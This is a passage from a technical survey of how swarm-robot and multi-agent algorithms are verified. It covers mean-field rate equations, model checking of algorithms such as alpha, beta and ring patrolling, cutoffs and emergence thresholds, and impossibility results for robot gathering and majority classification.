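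Calvert, Oh and Randall (2024), in *The Geometry of Fixed-Magnetization Spin Systems at Low Temperature*, proved a theorem for any number of particle types. The designer writes a table of penalties for contact between each pair of types. If the bias is strong enough and the region large enough, the particles almost always sort themselves into regions of mostly one type, with boundaries whose total penalty is close to the minimum possible. Versions of the compression, separation and magnetic-robot theorems follow as special cases. This theorem again concerns only the long run and leaves open how long the sorting takes.

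*Single Bridge Formation in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (Oh, Briones et al., 2024) proves that simple particles reliably form one bridge instead of several. The proof uses a simplified process that records only significant changes to the whole system and ignores the movements of individual particles.

### Rate equations

Often a designer needs to know only how many agents are doing each thing. The designer can calculate these numbers with mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular neighbours with the average over the group. In *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg show how to write the mean-field equations directly from a robot's controller. They assume that the agents are memoryless, meaning that an agent's next state depends only on its present one.

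Consider foraging robots that are either searching or resting, and let s be the fraction searching. Three things change s:

- A resting robot starts searching at a rate of a = 0.1 per minute, so an average rest lasts ten minutes.
- A searching robot goes home at a rate of b = 0.05 per minute.
- Searching robots also get in one another's way. Each one gives up for this reason at a rate of cs, where c = 0.1 per minute, because it meets others in proportion to how many are searching.

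The fraction searching therefore changes at the rate

ds/dt = a(1 − s) − bs − cs².

Setting this to zero gives s = 0.5. Without the crowding term, two thirds of the robots would be searching. If a disturbance moves s slightly away from 0.5, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every four minutes.

The number of robots affects c, even though it doesn't appear in the equation. Twice as many robots in the same arena meet twice as often, which doubles c and lowers s to 0.43. The prediction stays at 0.5 only if the arena grows with the swarm.

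### When the equation is accurate

Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 that equations of this kind become exact as the group grows. *A simple and general proof for the convergence of Markov processes* (2016) gives a modern version. If the rates depend only on the fractions of the whole group in each state, and vary continuously with those fractions, then over any fixed period the actual fractions converge to the equation's solution as the number of agents N goes to infinity.

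The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it did for the independent leader spacecraft. In the foraging example, the standard deviation of s is about 0.45/√N, or 4.5 percentage points for 100 robots. According to *Differential equation approximations for Markov chains* (2007), later work showed that the probability of a large error falls much faster, exponentially with N.

The restriction to a fixed period matters because a group that stays near the prediction for an hour may move far from it within a year. *Mean-field analysis of load balancing principles in large scale systems* (2023) states a separate theorem for long-run behaviour, which applies when the equation has a single stable state that attracts every solution.

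Lerman and colleagues cite models of ants dividing up tasks in which the average equations agreed with the full random model for as few as ten ants. In other small groups, the equations predict the wrong behaviour. Suppose ants feed at two identical sources. Each ant copies a randomly chosen nestmate about once a minute, and switches source on its own about once in 100 minutes. Copying favours neither source, so it cancels out of the rate equation, which predicts an even split. But Biancalani and Dyson (2013), in *Noise-Induced Bistable States and Their Mean Switching Time in Foraging Colonies*, found that, in a model of this kind, a colony below a critical size spends most of its time with nearly all the ants at one source and occasionally flips to the other. With these rates, the critical size is about 100 ants.

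Above that size the colony no longer flips, but the ants' choices are still correlated because they copy each other. In a colony of 1,000, the standard deviation of the share of ants at one source is about 11 percentage points, seven times what it would be if they chose independently.

Limited range causes a different error, because Kurtz's theorem assumes that every agent responds to the whole group, while real robots respond to those nearby. *Mean field limit of local density-dependent Markov processes on weighted Erdos-Renyi graphs* (2020) notes that the standard approximation fails for some models of epidemics on sparse networks. Even when each agent has its own equation, *Concentration and mean field approximation results for Markov processes on large networks* (2024) reports an error bound of order 1/√d, where d is the average number of neighbours. Adding robots therefore doesn't improve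 this guarantee if each one still senses only six others.

Foraging robots also crowd together near the nest, so *Characterizing The Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (2021) uses a separate encounter rate for robots on their way home. Such details can make a model much more accurate. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) simulated robots choosing between two options. Basic rate equations matched the simulations only qualitatively, while equations adapted to the particular robots matched them closely.

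### What "with high probability" leaves out

A property that is highly probable at any one moment can still fail at some point, so it isn't a safety property. The compression algorithm can reach every connected arrangement without holes, so if it runs forever it will, with probability one, stretch the group into a straight line again and again. These events are extremely rare for large groups, but only connectedness holds at every step, because the local checks protect it.

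Rate equations describe only the average, so they do not show rare events. In the foraging example s settles at 0.5, but in the full random model for ten robots, all of them rest at once about every two days. For twenty robots in an arena twice as large, this happens about once in 14 years. Both figures assume that nothing affects all the robots together. Dust that blinds every sensor, for example, could send a swarm of any size home on the first day.

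The waiting time for a rare event can also depend on what the group has already done. *Noise-induced manifolds* (2026) extends the model of ants at two food sources so that the source in use slowly runs out. The colony becomes more likely to leave the longer it stays, and it is unlikely to switch again soon after a switch. A formula with a constant switching rate would not capture either effect.

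Agents that adapt to one another are harder still, because the rates change. In *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, Liu, Winfield and Sa modelled robots that rest longer after collisions and failed searches, and less after successes, including those of teammates. Their equations track each batch of returning robots separately and use its experience to update a shared average resting time. The predictions matched simulations reasonably well, but Liu and colleagues had written the adaptation rule themselves and so could include it in the model.

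When agents learn, nobody writes their local rules in advance. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, studied agents that were rewarded for foraging but not for staying together. When the agents could see far enough, they changed abruptly from searching alone to searching collectively, and began to cluster. A rate equation based on the reward alone would have no term for clustering, and the clustering would undermine its assumption that agents meet at the average rate.

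## Checking every possible run of a small swarm

Unlike a rate equation, model checking can't miss a rare run, but the model must be finite and is usually very small.

### From robots to a failing run

One of a model checker's two inputs is a model in which each robot is a finite-state machine, with a list of states and the permitted steps between them. The checker combines these machines, so a state of the group consists of one state for each robot. The model must also specify a schedule that sets which robots may move at the same time.

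The other input is a property in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "at some moment from now on". "G no collision" is a safety property, and "F everyone is home" is a liveness property. The order of combined operators matters. "F G connected" means that from some moment on, a robot is always connected. "G F connected" means that whenever the robot loses contact, it later regains it.

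Runs go on forever, but the check can finish because the model has finitely many states. If a robot can lose contact permanently, some run must lead into a loop of states in which that robot is never connected. The program searches for such a loop and, if it finds one, prints the failing run, called a counterexample. If no such loop exists, the property holds on every run.

### Two robots pass and three fail

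Dixon and colleagues used a model checker called NuSMV on the alpha algorithm, in which a robot turns back when it has too few neighbours. Their wrap-around grid had between 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 squares, and a robot's neighbours are those in the eight squares around it. Besides a position and a heading, each robot has a mode: "forward" by default, and "coherence" from the moment it turns back until it finds a neighbour and turns left or right. A robot sidesteps if the square ahead is occupied. The threshold α is 1, so one neighbour is enough to count as connected. The robots start out connected, and the property is "G F connected" for every robot. The results depended on the schedule:

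| Schedule | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| All move at once | holds | fails |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | fails | fails |
| One at a time, in any order, once each per round | fails | fails |
| Any order and speed, but nobody waits forever | fails | fails |

When two robots move at once, they either share a heading and travel together forever, or they separate, reverse at the same moment and meet again. If they take turns instead, they can separate permanently. Suppose both are driving north, and the one in front moves out of range before the other has moved. Each responds as if it were leaving the swarm and turns round. This takes the robot behind away from its only neighbour, which was ahead of it. Both now drive south, two or three rows apart, and never meet.

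With three robots, the property fails even when all of them move at once. In the run NuSMV found on the 5 × 5 grid, robots 1 and 2 start in column 0, in rows 0 and 1, and head north. Robot 3 starts next to robot 1, in column 1, and heads south. After one step, robots 1 and 2 are in rows 1 and 2, while robot 3 has crossed the southern edge into row 4 and has no neighbours. It turns round and returns to row 0, but by then the others are in rows 2 and 3. All three now move north at the same speed, with robot 3 two rows behind robot 1. Five steps later they are in the same squares with the same headings and modes, so the loop can repeat forever.

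Robots 1 and 2 never turn back for robot 3 because each has the other as a neighbour. Dixon and colleagues identify this as a flaw that the algorithm's designer, Julien Nembrini, had already described, in which a robot or group connected to the rest by a single link can lose contact without the others reacting. Nembrini's later beta algorithm addresses it. Doubling the wireless range didn't remove the failure. Raising α to 2 didn't either, because all three robots could then drive in the same direction, each searching for the others.

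The wrap-around grid does not cause the failures. Dixon and colleagues proved that when all robots move at once, every larger grid has a failing run that doesn't rely on wrapping. They also reproduced the three-robot failures in a separate simulation.

The schedule is harder to choose. The researchers had expected the loosest schedule to be the most realistic, since real robots have no common clock, but it lets one robot take hundreds of steps while another waits. They concluded that simultaneous movement fits best, because the real robots travel at almost the same speed and check for neighbours several times per step. This is plausible, but they decided it after seeing the failures. The property failed for three robots under every schedule, but the positive result for two robots depends entirely on assuming simultaneous movement.

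### The growth in states

On the 5 × 5 grid, a robot can be in any of 200 states (25 squares × 4 headings × 2 modes). Two robots have 200² = 40,000 combinations, three have 8 million, and ten have about 10²³. A computer that examined a billion combinations a second would need about three million years for ten robots. This growth is called state explosion. Even a computer 200 times as fast could handle only one more robot in the same time. In 2012, some of the three-robot checks took several hours, while experiments with the alpha algorithm typically used 40 robots.

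There are fewer states to check because the robots are identical. If two of them swap places, the group is in effect in the same state. Ten robots can be arranged among ten given states in about 3.6 million ways, so treating these arrangements as one state reduces the total from 10²³ to about 3 × 10¹⁶. Checking a billion states a second would still take nearly a year.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

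A much larger saving is possible if positions don't matter. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, studied foraging robots that are always searching, grabbing food, depositing it, going home without any, or resting. They recorded only how many robots were doing each. For 100 robots, there are about 10⁷⁰ ways to assign the five activities to individuals, but only 4.6 million possible sets of counts. (Timers for each activity add more states in both cases.)

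A counting abstraction tracks only how many robots are doing each activity. It loses nothing if the robots are identical and their chances of changing activity depend only on these counts. But it leaves out the robots' positions, so it can't be used to check properties such as "no two robots collide" or "the swarm stays connected".

Konur and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker that can calculate the probability that a property holds. Their swarms had 100 to 500 robots and started with 2 million units of energy, which they spent on searching and regained from food. The researchers confirmed that the energy never fell below 1.9 million within the time limit, even when food became steadily scarcer.

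However, their model makes a second simplification by moving the expected number of robots, rounded to a whole number, from one activity to another at each step. It is therefore close to a rate equation, and checking all its runs doesn't cover the unlucky runs of a real swarm. This also affects how to read their probabilities. They report a probability of 0.59 that the swarm has at least its starting energy from a certain time onwards, for any group size in the range and any chance of finding food from 0 to 1. Since their simulated swarm gained energy when that chance was above a half and lost it below, the 0.59 seems to measure mainly the share of settings that are favourable. It isn't the chance that a particular swarm succeeds.

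In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt kept both chance and a simple form of position in their model. Small aircraft search a disaster area for a person and must set up a radio link with that person. Aircraft that reach an empty point on a branching grid stay there as relays. Others choose a branch at random, with odds that depend on a virtual version of ants' scent trails. To keep the model small, the team used ten-second steps, divided the scent into a few whole-number levels and launched exactly one aircraft per step.

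For five aircraft, the probability of reaching the person within 30 minutes ranged from 98 per cent at one of the nearest positions to 4 per cent at one of the farthest. A planner can use these probabilities to decide how many aircraft to send. But exhaustive checking worked only for five, six and seven aircraft, because the model had too many states with eight. For larger swarms, Gainer and colleagues used PRISM to sample random runs and estimate the probability, typically to within two percentage points. Their results broadly matched earlier simulations of the same swarm. Sampling scales much better but loses the main advantage of model checking, since a rare failure may not appear in any sampled run.

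### Published proofs that turned out to be wrong

Model checking has been most convincing as a test of handwritten proofs. A single failing run is enough to refute a claim that an algorithm always works, although checking one small case can't prove the claim.

One such claim concerned the Min-Algorithm, by Lélia Blin and colleagues, in which three robots patrol a ring of at least ten places. Each robot must visit every place repeatedly, and no two may occupy the same place at once. The robots have no memory, cannot send messages and share no sense of direction, but each can see where the others are. A robot looks, computes a move, then makes it. In the asynchronous version, any amount of time may pass between looking and moving, so a robot may act on an outdated view.

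*Formal Verification of Mobile Robot Protocols* (Bérard, Lafourcade and colleagues, 2016) checked the algorithm on a ring of ten places. The algorithm passed when robots looked and moved without delay, but the checker found a collision in the asynchronous version. Two of the algorithm's designers, Maria Potop-Butucaru and Sébastien Tixeuil, co-wrote the paper.

Doan (2019), in *Formal Specification and Model Checking of Distributed Systems with Rewriting Logic Meta-Programming*, lists a 16-step run that leads to a collision. The robots start side by side at places 1, 2 and 3 of a ring numbered from 0 to 9:

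1. The two outer robots both decide to move outwards. Robot 1 moves to 0, but robot 3 is delayed.
2. Robot 1 looks again, sees a pair of robots nearby and decides to back away to 9. Now it is delayed too.
3. Robot 3 makes its old move to 4. The others continue by the rules until robot 2 is at 3 and robot 3 is at 5. Robot 2 then decides to move to 4, and is delayed.
4. Robot 1 finally moves to 9, looks again and continues to 8. In this new arrangement, the rules tell robot 3 to move to 4, and it does.
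5. Robot 2 makes its old move to 4 and collides with robot 3.

Each decision was correct for the arrangement the robot saw. According to *Certified Universal Gathering in R² for Oblivious Mobile Robots* (2016), the original proof had not considered every behaviour the asynchronous model allows. Testing could easily have missed the problem too, because Doan found that on the ring of ten, only the start with three adjacent robots led to a collision.

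Bérard and colleagues repaired the algorithm by changing one rule. In the arrangement at step 2, the new rule moves robot 3 outwards instead of moving robot 1. Robot 3 had already decided on that move, so its outdated decision does no harm. They checked the new version on rings of 10, 11, 13, 14 and 16 places, then proved it by induction for every permitted ring size. They wrote the induction by hand and hoped to automate it later.

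Errors also occurred without delays. Blin and colleagues had published algorithms for larger teams, on rings with exactly five more places than robots. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) tested these with all robots moving at once, using a solver to search for arrangements that lead to a collision. The version for six robots was safe, but those for 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12 robots were not. The designers had known only about the failure with five.

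Doan, Bonnet and Ogata (2018), in *Model Checking of Robot Gathering*, examined an algorithm by Gianlorenzo D'Angelo and colleagues meant to bring all the robots on a ring to one place. Its published argument relies on a lemma that a "collect" phase ends with robots stacked at exactly two places. Doan's thesis reports a run with eight robots on a ring of 13 places in which this phase never ends. This run violates liveness, whereas the exploration algorithms violated safety. The thesis also lists special cases that the designers left out.

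Checking can also extend a proof. The hand proof for another exploration algorithm covered only teams of about 17 robots or more. Bérard and colleagues found that the algorithm also worked for five robots on every ring from 6 to 18 places, provided that the starting pattern didn't repeat around the ring. They stopped a check of seven robots on 14 places after a day.

### The gap between model and machine

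These refutations concern algorithms defined on a ring of discrete places, so the model matches the algorithm closely. Physical robots move in continuous space, which has infinitely many positions. *Using Model Checking to Formally Verify Rendezvous Algorithms for Robots with Lights* (2019) concludes that model checking can handle such space only through a more abstract model, and someone then has to justify the abstraction. A proof assistant, which checks each step of a human-written proof, doesn't need a finite model. *Certified Universal Gathering in R² for Oblivious Mobile Robots* used one to develop a gathering algorithm for the plane together with its proof.

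A simplification may also remove an important failure from the model. Gainer and colleagues assumed that differences in altitude always prevent collisions, but in the simulations on which they based their model, about 195 of 7,500 aircraft (2.6 per cent) collided. PRISM can't find these collisions in the model, however thoroughly it searches.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, address this gap by comparing several kinds of evidence, a method they call corroborative verification. They study a cloakroom where five robots wander at random, pick up three carriers and deliver them to one side. One requirement is that no robot ever enters a "red zone" in front of the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built PRISM models from the simulation data.

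All the methods showed robots entering the red zone. In the detailed simulation, a robot was there for an average of 46 seconds per trial, compared with 73 seconds in the real trials. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 in reality. The simulator correctly predicted that the swarm would break the rule, but underestimated how long the robots would spend in these areas. The real figures are rough because the cameras lost track of robots underneath carriers.

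The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because the PRISM models use averages from the simulations. They can't independently confirm the simulations or reveal behaviour that the simulators never produced. The violation was also easy to find, because the robots moved at random and had no rule for avoiding the exit. The five real trials would have had a 95 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs in one trial in a hundred.

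The comparison still helped improve the design. Abeywickrama and colleagues found that the robots in the simple simulator spent more time avoiding things than working, which could lead to livelock, where robots keep moving but make no progress. They proposed a random time limit on avoidance, and a radio beacon at the fire exit so that robots can stay away from the exit. The engineers who built the formal model also noticed that the simple simulator had no state for dropping off a carrier, so robots went directly from picking one up to searching for the next. The designers then added the missing state.

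## Proofs for any number of agents, and limits on local rules

Even a thorough model check covers only one swarm size. The size changes when robots break down or operators add new ones, and a result for ten robots may not hold for eleven. Suppose each box in a warehouse takes two robots to lift, and every robot waits until it finds a partner, which it then keeps. Ten robots always form five pairs, but if there are eleven, one waits forever.

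People have proved some properties for any number of agents, such as that averaging never widens a group's range, by reasoning about a single agent and its neighbours. Parameterised verification aims to automate such proofs, showing that a property holds for every number of agents or for every number above some bound.

### Why no algorithm can check every system

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that the general problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet (2025) note in *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* that this proof needs only a single agent whose description depends on a number n.

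Such proofs hide an arbitrary computer program inside the system. For example, the agent might run the program for n steps and sound an alarm if the program has finished by then. The alarm stays silent for every n only if the program never finishes. An algorithm that could check every n could therefore tell whether any given program runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Checking every n up to a million isn't enough, because the program may finish one step later.

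The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all systems, but not algorithms for restricted classes of agents or proofs about particular rules. Whether an algorithm exists for a class depends heavily on what its agents can distinguish. According to Bertrand and colleagues, even simple properties are often undecidable when agents have individual identities, whereas algorithms exist for identical finite-state agents that meet in pairs.

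### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number of agents such that checking a property in a system of that size shows whether it holds in all larger ones. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, showed how to find cutoffs for one class of identical agents and added the method to an existing model checker. They had to leave "at the next step" out of their logic because it can be used to count agents. For example, if agents pass a token around a ring, one agent per step, then "the token first returns after exactly ten steps" is true only when there are ten agents. Allowing such properties makes the problem undecidable again.

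Many systems have no cutoff. The warehouse has none, because its robots succeed when their number is even and fail when it is odd. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, therefore asked whether an algorithm can determine if a cutoff exists. Their agents are identical finite-state machines that change state when two of them meet. A cutoff exists if every sufficiently large group can bring all its members to a final state.

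For groups without a leader, they proved that if n agents can succeed and n + 1 agents can too, then so can any group of n² or more. The large group divides into teams of n and n + 1, and each team finishes separately. For example, if ten agents can succeed and eleven can too, then 137 can succeed as six teams of ten and seven of eleven. Here, checking two neighbouring sizes is enough to establish the property for all sizes from n² up. But the property is weak, because it requires only that some run succeeds, and other runs may still fail.

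This argument fails if the group has a leader, since only one team can include the leader. An algorithm still exists, but Horn and Sangnier proved that its running time can exceed any fixed tower of exponentials. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020) proved in *Finding Cut-offs in Leaderless Rendez-vous Protocols is Easy* that without a leader, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the agents' description. The cutoff itself may be exponentially large.

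A small change to the property can affect the difficulty of the problem as much as adding a leader. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that an algorithm can quickly decide whether some group can get at least one agent into a given state. Deciding whether some group can get exactly one agent there is as hard as the problem with a leader, because the algorithm has to account for every extra agent instead of ignoring them.

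### The emergence threshold

In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) looked for properties that are guaranteed to hold once a swarm is large enough. They call a property emergent if it holds for every swarm with at least a certain number of agents, the emergence threshold. In smaller swarms, the property may hold or fail.

Their procedure relies on the fact that a property usually mentions only a few robots at once. "Every robot ends up connected to every other" mentions two, and because the robots are identical, checking one pair covers all pairs. The procedure has three steps:

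1. Follow those two robots exactly. For all the others, record only which states at least one of them occupies. Three robots in states a, a and b give the record {a, b}, and so might three hundred. One finite model therefore represents every size.
2. Cut off each run of this model once it has repeated a loop so often that further repetitions can't affect the property. The number of repetitions depends on how many temporal operators are nested in the property.
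3. Count how many robots it takes to produce each remaining run. If robots must leave one state for three different states at the same moment, and the previous step supplied only one robot, the run needs two more. The largest total over all runs, plus the two robots followed exactly, is the number the procedure returns.

The procedure works because a larger swarm can do everything a smaller one can. An added robot can start in the same state as an existing one and copy it. The other robots don't react to the copy, because in this model a robot senses which actions its neighbours take but not how many neighbours take them. Adding robots can therefore only add behaviours, and once there are enough robots to produce every run in the shortened model, no relevant behaviour is missing. A single model check at that size shows whether the property holds in every swarm of at least that size or in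 none.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a simplified version of the beta algorithm, which Nembrini designed to repair the alpha algorithm. When a robot loses contact with a neighbour, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still sense the lost robot, and turns back if too few can. Otherwise, if it has gained neighbours, it turns left or right at random. If neither rule applies, it drives on. The arena is a 5 × 5 grid that wraps around, and robots sense one square in each direction. The property is that every robot knows it will eventually be connected to every other robot, directly or through others, and stay connected forever. A robot "knows" something if it is true in every situation that fits the robot's own state.

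The computed threshold is 16. The property fails for 16 robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm and is not emergent. No number of simulations or checks of individual swarm sizes could have established this.

The failure means only that the robots aren't certain to form a stable cluster. As with the alpha algorithm, two groups that head the same way just out of each other's range never meet.

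Kouvaros and Lomuscio set β to 0, which also makes the result weaker evidence about the beta algorithm. They write that a robot turns back if its count is "less than" β. A count can't be less than zero, so if their model follows this wording exactly, the robots would never turn back for a lost neighbour, and the result would apply to the algorithm without its main safeguard.

State explosion is another limit. Sixteen robots, each with only a position and a heading, have 10³² joint states, so confirming a property would be very hard even if it held at the threshold. In 2015 the procedure had no software implementation.

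The method requires every robot to follow one of a fixed number of finite-state templates, all robots to move in step, and the arena to be finite and stay the same size. "Every larger swarm" therefore includes a thousand robots on the same 25 squares, which the model allows because robots can share a square. A designer would more likely build an arena forty times as large for a thousand robots, which the method doesn't cover.

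Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied related methods to the alpha algorithm in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015) and to swarms that must reach a common opinion in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*.

### Thresholds for swarms that act at random

In a large swarm whose agents choose actions at random, every action possible at a given step is almost certain to be taken by at least one agent. This makes a large swarm simpler in one respect than a small one. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2018) build a model in which every possible action does occur, and calculate the probability of the desired event in it. The property is emergent if this probability is above the level the designer requires, and not emergent if it is below. They then find a number of agents large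 enough to make the model's assumption sufficiently likely to hold.

They tested this on simulated ants that must visit every cell of a grid. Each ant adds one to a number stored on its cell, then moves to a neighbouring cell with the lowest number, choosing at random between ties. All the ants start in one corner, and the grid wraps around. On a 3 × 3 grid, no cell is more than two moves away, and the deadline of seven time steps is just long enough for two moves. The computed threshold is 16 ants for a 25 per cent chance of visiting every cell in time, and 51 ants for 99 per cent.

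The figure of 51 is easy to check by hand. When there are many ants, an ant's first two moves follow one of eight equally likely routes. The chance that 51 ants leave a particular route unused is (7/8)⁵¹, or about 0.0011, so the chance that they leave any of the eight unused is below 0.9 per cent. But two routes lead to each of the four farthest cells, so the ants don't need to use all eight. By a similar calculation, 24 ants are enough, so the computed threshold is safe but about twice as high as necessary.

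Thresholds rise quickly with grid size. On a 5 × 5 grid, the threshold for a 99 per cent chance is 183 ants. On a 10 × 10 grid, the program confirmed in four seconds that a threshold exists for a 25 per cent chance, but timed out while calculating it.

The method covers only properties with a deadline. Without a deadline, checking a property for every swarm size is undecidable for probabilistic agents too, and the procedure in Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* doesn't always give an answer.

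### Searching backwards, and shared resources

Safety properties can also be checked without a cutoff. In *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) start from a description of the bad states, such as "some attacker has reached the target", and work out which states could lead there in one step. They repeat this until they either reach a possible starting state, which means the system is unsafe for some number of agents, or find no new states, which means it is safe for every number. The search is certain to finish only if the conditions on the agents' actions have a suitable form.

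In their example, robots attack a position through waypoint A or waypoint B. A cannon blocks A with an electromagnetic pulse and fires at any robots in B, hitting at least one. A single attacker never gets through, but two that reach B together might, because the shot may hit only one of them. The method can also handle fixed background data, such as which paths are covered in snow, even if the data are not known in advance. Felli and colleagues did not cover data that agents can change, which they left to future work.

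*Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (October 2026) deals with agents that store and compare values from an unlimited range. It shows that one version of the reachability problem is undecidable even with two shared registers and two local ones.

Shared counters are more manageable. In Roupin's *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026), any number of identical processes can raise a counter, lower it if it is above zero, or test whether it is zero. In general, no algorithm can decide whether there is some number of processes for which one of them can reach a given state. With only one counter, or without tests for zero, an algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. The case without tests for zero covers semaphores, which programs use to control access to shared resources. But the counters must start at zero. If one starts at 1, the first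 process to lower it becomes different from all the others, and Roupin notes that this makes the problem much harder.

Bertrand and colleagues study a single agent that must reach its goal against an unknown number of opponents. The agent can narrow down that number from what happens during the game. An algorithm can always decide whether the agent has a strategy that wins however many opponents there are. It tracks the set of opponent counts that are still possible, though there may be exponentially many such sets. The team's programs solved test games with thousands of combined states in under five minutes.

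In several of these problems, verification becomes much harder once one agent can be told apart from the rest. Groups of identical agents are easier to check, but they can't perform some simple tasks.

### Two robots that can't be sure to meet

One such task is for two robots to meet. Suzuki and Yamashita (1999), in *Distributed Anonymous Mobile Robots*, treat robots as points in the plane that all follow the same rule. The robots have no shared coordinates and can't send messages. At unpredictable moments, each robot sees where the others are and moves. The robots may act together or one at a time, but each acts infinitely often. A memoryless robot's move depends only on what it sees at that moment.

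One obvious rule is for each robot to move to the midpoint between them. If two robots 8 metres apart move at the same time, they meet at once. If they take turns, the gap shrinks to 4 metres, then 2, then 1, and never reaches zero. Another obvious rule is to move to the other robot's position. This works if they take turns, but if they always move at the same time, they swap places forever.

Suzuki and Yamashita proved that every fixed rule without memory or randomness fails to bring some pair of robots together under some schedule. If a rule always worked, there would have to be an arrangement in which, when both robots act, one moves to the other's position and the other stays where it is. Otherwise, a schedule could always keep them apart by letting only one robot act whenever both would move to the same new point, so that it arrives alone, and letting both act whenever one acting alone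 would reach the other, so that the other moves away.

In another arrangement, one robot stays and the other moves to it. The robots share no coordinates, so the moving robot's coordinates could be shifted and rotated to make it see exactly what the staying robot sees. It has the same rule and no memory, so it would then stay too. Nothing would change, so both robots would stay where they are forever.

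Courtieu, Rieg and colleagues (2014), in *Impossibility of Gathering, a Certification*, checked a version of this theorem with the proof assistant Coq. Their version covers any even number of robots if half of them may start at one point and half at another. It holds even if no robot may act more than once between two actions of another, though a robot's coordinates may change each time it acts. The proof covers every possible rule, whereas a model checker examines one algorithm at a time. The main file has about 200 lines of definitions and 250 lines of proof.

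Several different resources remove the limit:

- **Memory.** Each robot drives at right angles to the line between them until it has seen the other change position twice. By then, both can work out where they started, and they meet halfway between those two points.
- **Timing.** If the robots always act at the same moment, the midpoint rule works.
- **Shared direction.** If both have compasses that agree, the robot farther west can wait while the other comes to it. (If neither is farther west, the northern one waits.) *The Gathering Problem for Two Oblivious Robots with Unreliable Compasses* (2011) gives a method for compasses that agree and also studies what happens when they don't.
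- **Randomness.** Each time a robot acts, it tosses a coin to decide whether to stay or go to the other's place. If the robots are within reach of each other, they meet with probability 1/2 at every step, whether one or both act, so they meet eventually with probability one.

A third robot also helps. Suzuki and Yamashita gave a rule that needs no memory and always brings three or more robots together if they start at different points. The rule first brings at least two robots to a single point, and the others then join them there.

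For many purposes the limit hardly matters. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that the midpoint rule brings two robots arbitrarily close together. Starting from 8 metres apart, robots that take turns are less than a millimetre apart after 13 moves. The theorem rules out an exact meeting, which matters if the robots have to recognise that they have finished.

Symmetry limits the patterns that robots can form, even if they have unlimited memory. If four robots start in a square, each with its coordinates turned to match its corner, and all act at the same time, they will always form a square or meet at its centre. Suzuki and Yamashita proved that a single point and a regular polygon are the only patterns that robots can be guaranteed to form from every starting position. If the robots have memory and agree on a direction, they can form any pattern.

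### Finding the majority

A second limit concerns groups that have to count. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, here joined into a ring, that all update simultaneously by the same rule. In the simplest kind, each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on the cells within a fixed radius r. The majority problem is to find a rule that turns every cell to 1 if most cells start at 1, and to 0 if most start at 0. The number of cells is odd, so there are no ties.

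A central program could find the majority by counting, but a single cell can't, because the majority is a property of the whole ring and information travels only a limited distance at each step, as *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) explains. Land and Belew proved in 1995 that no two-state rule of fixed radius gives the right answer for every starting configuration, even if the cells can take as long as they need.

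A short argument shows why. Suppose that a perfect rule exists. It must leave a ring of all 0s or all 1s unchanged. It also can't turn a majority of 1s into a majority of 0s, or the reverse, even for one step, because the ring would then go on to the wrong answer. Now place a single 1 on a long ring of 0s. After one step, there are three possibilities:

- The 1 has disappeared. In that case, build a ring with one long block of 1s and, among the 0s, more than 2r single 1s too far apart to affect one another. Choose the lengths so that the 1s have a majority of one cell. After a step, all the single 1s are gone, and the block can have grown by at most r cells at each end. The 1s have lost their majority.
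- It has become two or more 1s. Build the same kind of ring, but with the 1s just short of a majority. After a step, the single 1s have at least doubled, and the block has lost at most r cells at each end. The 1s have gained a majority they should not have.
- There is still exactly one 1, though it may have moved. The same then happens at every later step, so the ring never becomes all 0s, which is the right answer.

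Every case contradicts the assumption that the rule is perfect. The argument works for any radius r, so enlarging the radius doesn't help. According to *Deterministic Computing Mechanism for Perfect Density Classification* (2016), no perfect rule exists for two-dimensional grids either. *One Dimensional nary Density Classification Using Two Cellular Automaton Rules* proves that a single rule also can't find the most common of several values.

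As with the two robots, a small addition is enough. Henryk Fukś showed in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* that applying two simple rules in succession solves the problem perfectly. Under the first, each 1 moves one cell to the right if that cell is 0, like a car in traffic. Under the second, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. On a ring of seven cells that starts as 1110000, the traffic rule gives 1101000 and then 1010100. The majority rule then gives 0101000, 0010000 and finally 0000000. The traffic rule never changes the number of 1s, but it spreads them out until no two cells with the less common value are adjacent, which lets the majority rule remove that value.

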